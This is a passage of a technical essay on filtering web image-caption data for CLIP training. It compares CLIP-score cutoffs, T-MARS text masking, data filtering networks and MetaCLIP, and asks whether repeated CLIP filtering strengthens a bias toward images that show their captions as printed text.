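| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.9% |
| LAION's rule | 13 million | 23.0% | 30.7% |
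| CLIP score, top 30 percent | 38 million | 27.3% | 33.8% |
| Text match | 34 million | 29.4% | 34.4% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| T-MARS and C-SSFT | 23 million | 33.8% | 37.1% |

T-MARS alone beats filtering by CLIP score by 5.7 points on ImageNet. The paper claims a margin of 6.5 points, but that figure matches the result for T-MARS combined with C-SSFT.

The text-match row probably includes a CLIP-score filter. Text matching alone is unlikely to shrink a pool from 128 million pairs to 34 million, but removing about a tenth of the 38 million pairs in the row above would leave about 34 million. If the row does include one, the extra 2.1 points on ImageNet are the gain from adding text matching to a CLIP-score filter, not from text matching alone.

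T-MARS also keeps a third fewer pairs than the CLIP-score filter, so some of its gain could come from a stricter cutoff. The LAION experiments avoid this problem because both filters kept half of the pool. With 64 million pairs, ResNet-50 reached 25.7 percent with the ordinary score and 32.5 percent with the masked score, while ViT-B/32 reached 20.1 and 25.8 percent. These gains of 6 to 7 points are the best evidence that masking the text itself improves object recognition.

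For ResNet-50, the advantage of T-MARS over unfiltered LAION data grew from 0.9 points with 2 million pairs to 6.1 points with 64 million, or about one point each time the pool doubled. This trend may not hold for billions of pairs. Cao and colleagues gained only 2.1 points when they removed images containing text from a pool of 1.1 billion pairs, although this doesn't disprove the trend because their pool and filter were different. Yu and colleagues also found that filters developed on DataComp's medium pool gave inconsistent results on the large one.

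A filter can do even better on ImageNet without masking any text. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) used a CLIP model trained specifically to select data and reached 37.1 percent on ImageNet with the medium pool. Its average over 38 tasks was 37.3 percent, compared with 36.1 for T-MARS. However, Fang, Jose and colleagues had fine-tuned the filter partly on ImageNet's training images. On the large pool, they found that fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet and two captioning datasets raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but the 38-task average by only 1 point. Maini and colleagues deliberately avoided fine-tuning a filter on ImageNet, which they regarded as leaking information about the test into the training data.

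Nobody seems to have used Fang and colleagues' network to score images with the text masked. This would be an obvious filter to try when training a model that doesn't need to read text in images.

### Why a second CLIP-score cut doesn't help

Filtering by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6 to 27.3 percent on DataComp's raw pool. But on 64 million LAION pairs, keeping the half with the highest CLIP scores lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.3 to 25.7 percent.

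A raw pool contains many captions that have nothing to do with their images, and the first CLIP-score cut removes most of them. LAION has already been filtered this way. Only 3.7 percent of the 500 hand-sorted pairs had no match at all, so a second cut has few mismatches left to remove. It still favors images with their captions printed in them, and it discards ordinary photographs whose captions match only moderately well. If the score distribution is roughly normal near the top, each stricter cutoff also raises the share of images with printed captions.

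The loss from keeping the top half is small. ResNet-50 did slightly worse in all six LAION pools, which ranged from 2 million to 64 million pairs. ViT-B/32 did slightly better in the three smallest pools and slightly worse in the three largest. A moderate second cut therefore seems useless but not seriously harmful.

A stricter filter can do real damage. Radenovic and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on versions of LAION-2B, training each model on 4 billion samples. Their rules require a caption to describe an object in some detail and mention an action.

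| Filter on LAION-2B | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Finding a COCO image from its caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 billion | 60.8% | 33.7% |
| CLIP score of at least 0.35 | 440 million | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Caption rules | 642 million | 58.7% | 35.9% |
| Caption rules and text match | 438 million | 61.5% | 37.6% |

The second and fourth sets are almost the same size, yet their ImageNet accuracy differs by 9 points, so a smaller training set can't explain the loss from the CLIP cutoff. Radenovic and colleagues think the cutoff was too strict and removed many useful pairs. Too much caption text in the remaining images would also fit the result, but they did not measure how much text the high-scoring set contained.

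Text matching removed about a third of the pairs that had passed the caption rules, and accuracy improved on both tasks. That experiment did not test text matching without the caption rules. The results in *T-MARS* suggest that text matching also works alone, since it raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points on 64 million LAION pairs.

The choice of filter depends first on whether a CLIP model has already filtered the data. If it has, raising the CLIP-score threshold is a poor way to improve quality. Masking the text in the images and scoring them again is better for object recognition, but a model that has to read needs some pairs with caption text kept or added back.

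### What later datasets use

Repeated CLIP filtering could in principle strengthen the bias toward printed captions. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, which was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. If OpenCLIP favors printed captions more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP does and is used to filter the next dataset, the model trained on that dataset might favor them more strongly still.

Most later filters have gone back to OpenAI's original model instead. *Who's in and who's out?* reports that DataComp computes its scores with ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14. DataComp-1B adds a second filter that selects images similar to those in ImageNet, but according to Fang and colleagues it still relies on OpenAI's CLIP. DataComp-1B therefore belongs to the first round of filtering, as LAION does, rather than to a second round that uses a model trained on LAION.

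Fang and colleagues' own network is less directly derived from OpenAI's CLIP. They started with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights, trained on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked, and then fine-tuned the network. They used it to keep the top 15 percent of CommonPool, which became DFN-2B. Better training captions may have made the network less dependent on printed words, but it still scores the whole image, including any text in it.

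They also showed that a filter doesn't have to start from OpenAI's weights. They trained one from scratch on three public datasets: the two Conceptual Captions sets and 15 million pairs from Shutterstock. On DataComp's medium pool, a model trained on the data this filter selected reached 30.7 percent on ImageNet, compared with 28.5 percent for a model trained on data selected by OpenAI's CLIP. The new filter inherits nothing from OpenAI's CLIP, but it may still prefer images with text, because its training datasets may also include images with their captions printed in them.

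MetaCLIP, a 2023 project at Meta, selects image-caption pairs by keywords in the captions and balances how often each keyword occurs. Its successor, Meta CLIP 2, extends this approach to captions in many languages. Under such rules, printing the caption in the image neither helps nor hurts a pair's chance of selection. A model trained on the selected pairs can still learn to read text in images, as OpenAI's CLIP did after a similar selection by search queries.

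Newer methods often build on the same foundations. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) presents FLYT, a learned filter, and a version that combines other filters, including a rebuilt data filtering network that starts from OpenAI's CLIP and trains on CC12M. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses UniFilter, a multimodal language model, to judge the quality of image-text pairs. UniFilter helps most with retrieval, perhaps because it favors fluent and readable captions.

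*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) replaces individual phrases in a caption to test how well each fits the image, and uses the results to choose training pairs. *TuringViT* (2026) takes images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, generates new captions, and keeps those that fit their own image better than others in a comparison pool.

| Dataset or method | Does it still reward printed captions? | Reason |
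|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | Yes | It uses OpenAI's CLIP score |
| DFN-2B | Probably | The network scores images with their text visible |
| MetaCLIP and Meta CLIP 2 | No | They select by the words in the caption |
| FLYT | Probably | One version uses a filter descended from OpenAI's CLIP |
| UniFilter | Unknown | The language model may count printed words as a good match |
| Phrase replacement | Probably | Replacing a phrase printed in the image should make the match worse |
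| TuringViT | Possibly | A new caption that quotes a printed name is easy to tell from others |

Only the first and third verdicts follow directly from how the data is selected. The others are inferences that someone could check by scoring the same images with and without their text.

Plain CLIP scoring is still used as a baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compared the top 30 percent of DataComp's small pool by CLIP score with filters that Anthropic's Claude Code devised. The agent revised its filters according to the benchmark results, so it had a reason to remove caption text only if doing so improved those results. Only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million pairs were still available, so the results are hard to compare with those from 2023.

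### Has the loop gone past one turn?

For *Devil in the Number*, Xu and colleagues scored DataComp's small pool with a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, then trained new CLIP models on the selected pairs. LAION-2B had itself been selected with OpenAI's CLIP, so this was a second round of using one CLIP model to choose training data for another.

The experiment can't show whether the preference for printed captions grew, because Xu and colleagues changed the captions as well as the filter model, removing numbers and bracketed text before scoring. Their new models reached 4.8 percent on ImageNet with the top 30 percent of pairs and 4.6 percent with the top 40 percent, compared with 5.0 and 4.5 percent for DataComp's ordinary CLIP filter. Xu and colleagues did not test how well their models read text in images, and models this weak are unlikely to reveal much about it.

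*Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023) provides a second, less certain case. It compares several filter models on DataComp's small pool, including OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14, which was probably trained on LAION-2B. Filtering with this model gave an average benchmark score of 0.154, compared with 0.171 for OpenAI's much smaller ViT-B/32. Again, the comparison doesn't measure the ability to read text in images.

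The C-SSFT filter may be a third case, since it starts from an OpenCLIP model, though *T-MARS* doesn't name the model's training data. In the hand-sorted sample, it kept 91 percent of the text-only pairs and 89 percent of the pairs with a matching picture and no text. These rates show no clear preference for text, but the filter removes only a tenth of the data, so a preference would be hard to detect.

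Fang and colleagues considered using each improved CLIP model to filter data for the next. They found that a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered, and that a model 30 percent less accurate than OpenAI's could filter just as well. Yu and colleagues also found that a stronger model did not make a better filter. These results give dataset builders little reason to replace OpenAI's model with a newer one, which may be why this cycle has not continued at a large scale.

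*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) comes closest to deliberately running the loop. As its title suggests, it repeatedly selects data using the model itself. Its experiments use 11.49 million pairs from DataComp's small pool and the standard 38 classification and retrieval tasks. Misleading words in images barely affected models trained on the medium pool, which is ten times as large, so even several rounds at this scale might not reveal a growing tendency to read text in images.

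Westerhoff and colleagues found that models trained on data selected by OpenAI's CLIP were easier to mislead with printed words than models trained on unfiltered data from the same pool. There is no comparable result for a second round, in which a model trained on the filtered data would select the training data for another model.

A second turn wouldn't necessarily make the problem worse, either. If each new model filters a fresh raw pool, the share of caption text starts from that pool's level. After filtering, the share is higher than in the first turn only if the new model gives caption text a larger advantage relative to the spread of its scores. Available test results conflict on whether OpenCLIP gives it a larger advantage than OpenAI's CLIP does. Filtering the same dataset repeatedly is different, because each cut starts with the text pairs that the last one favored.
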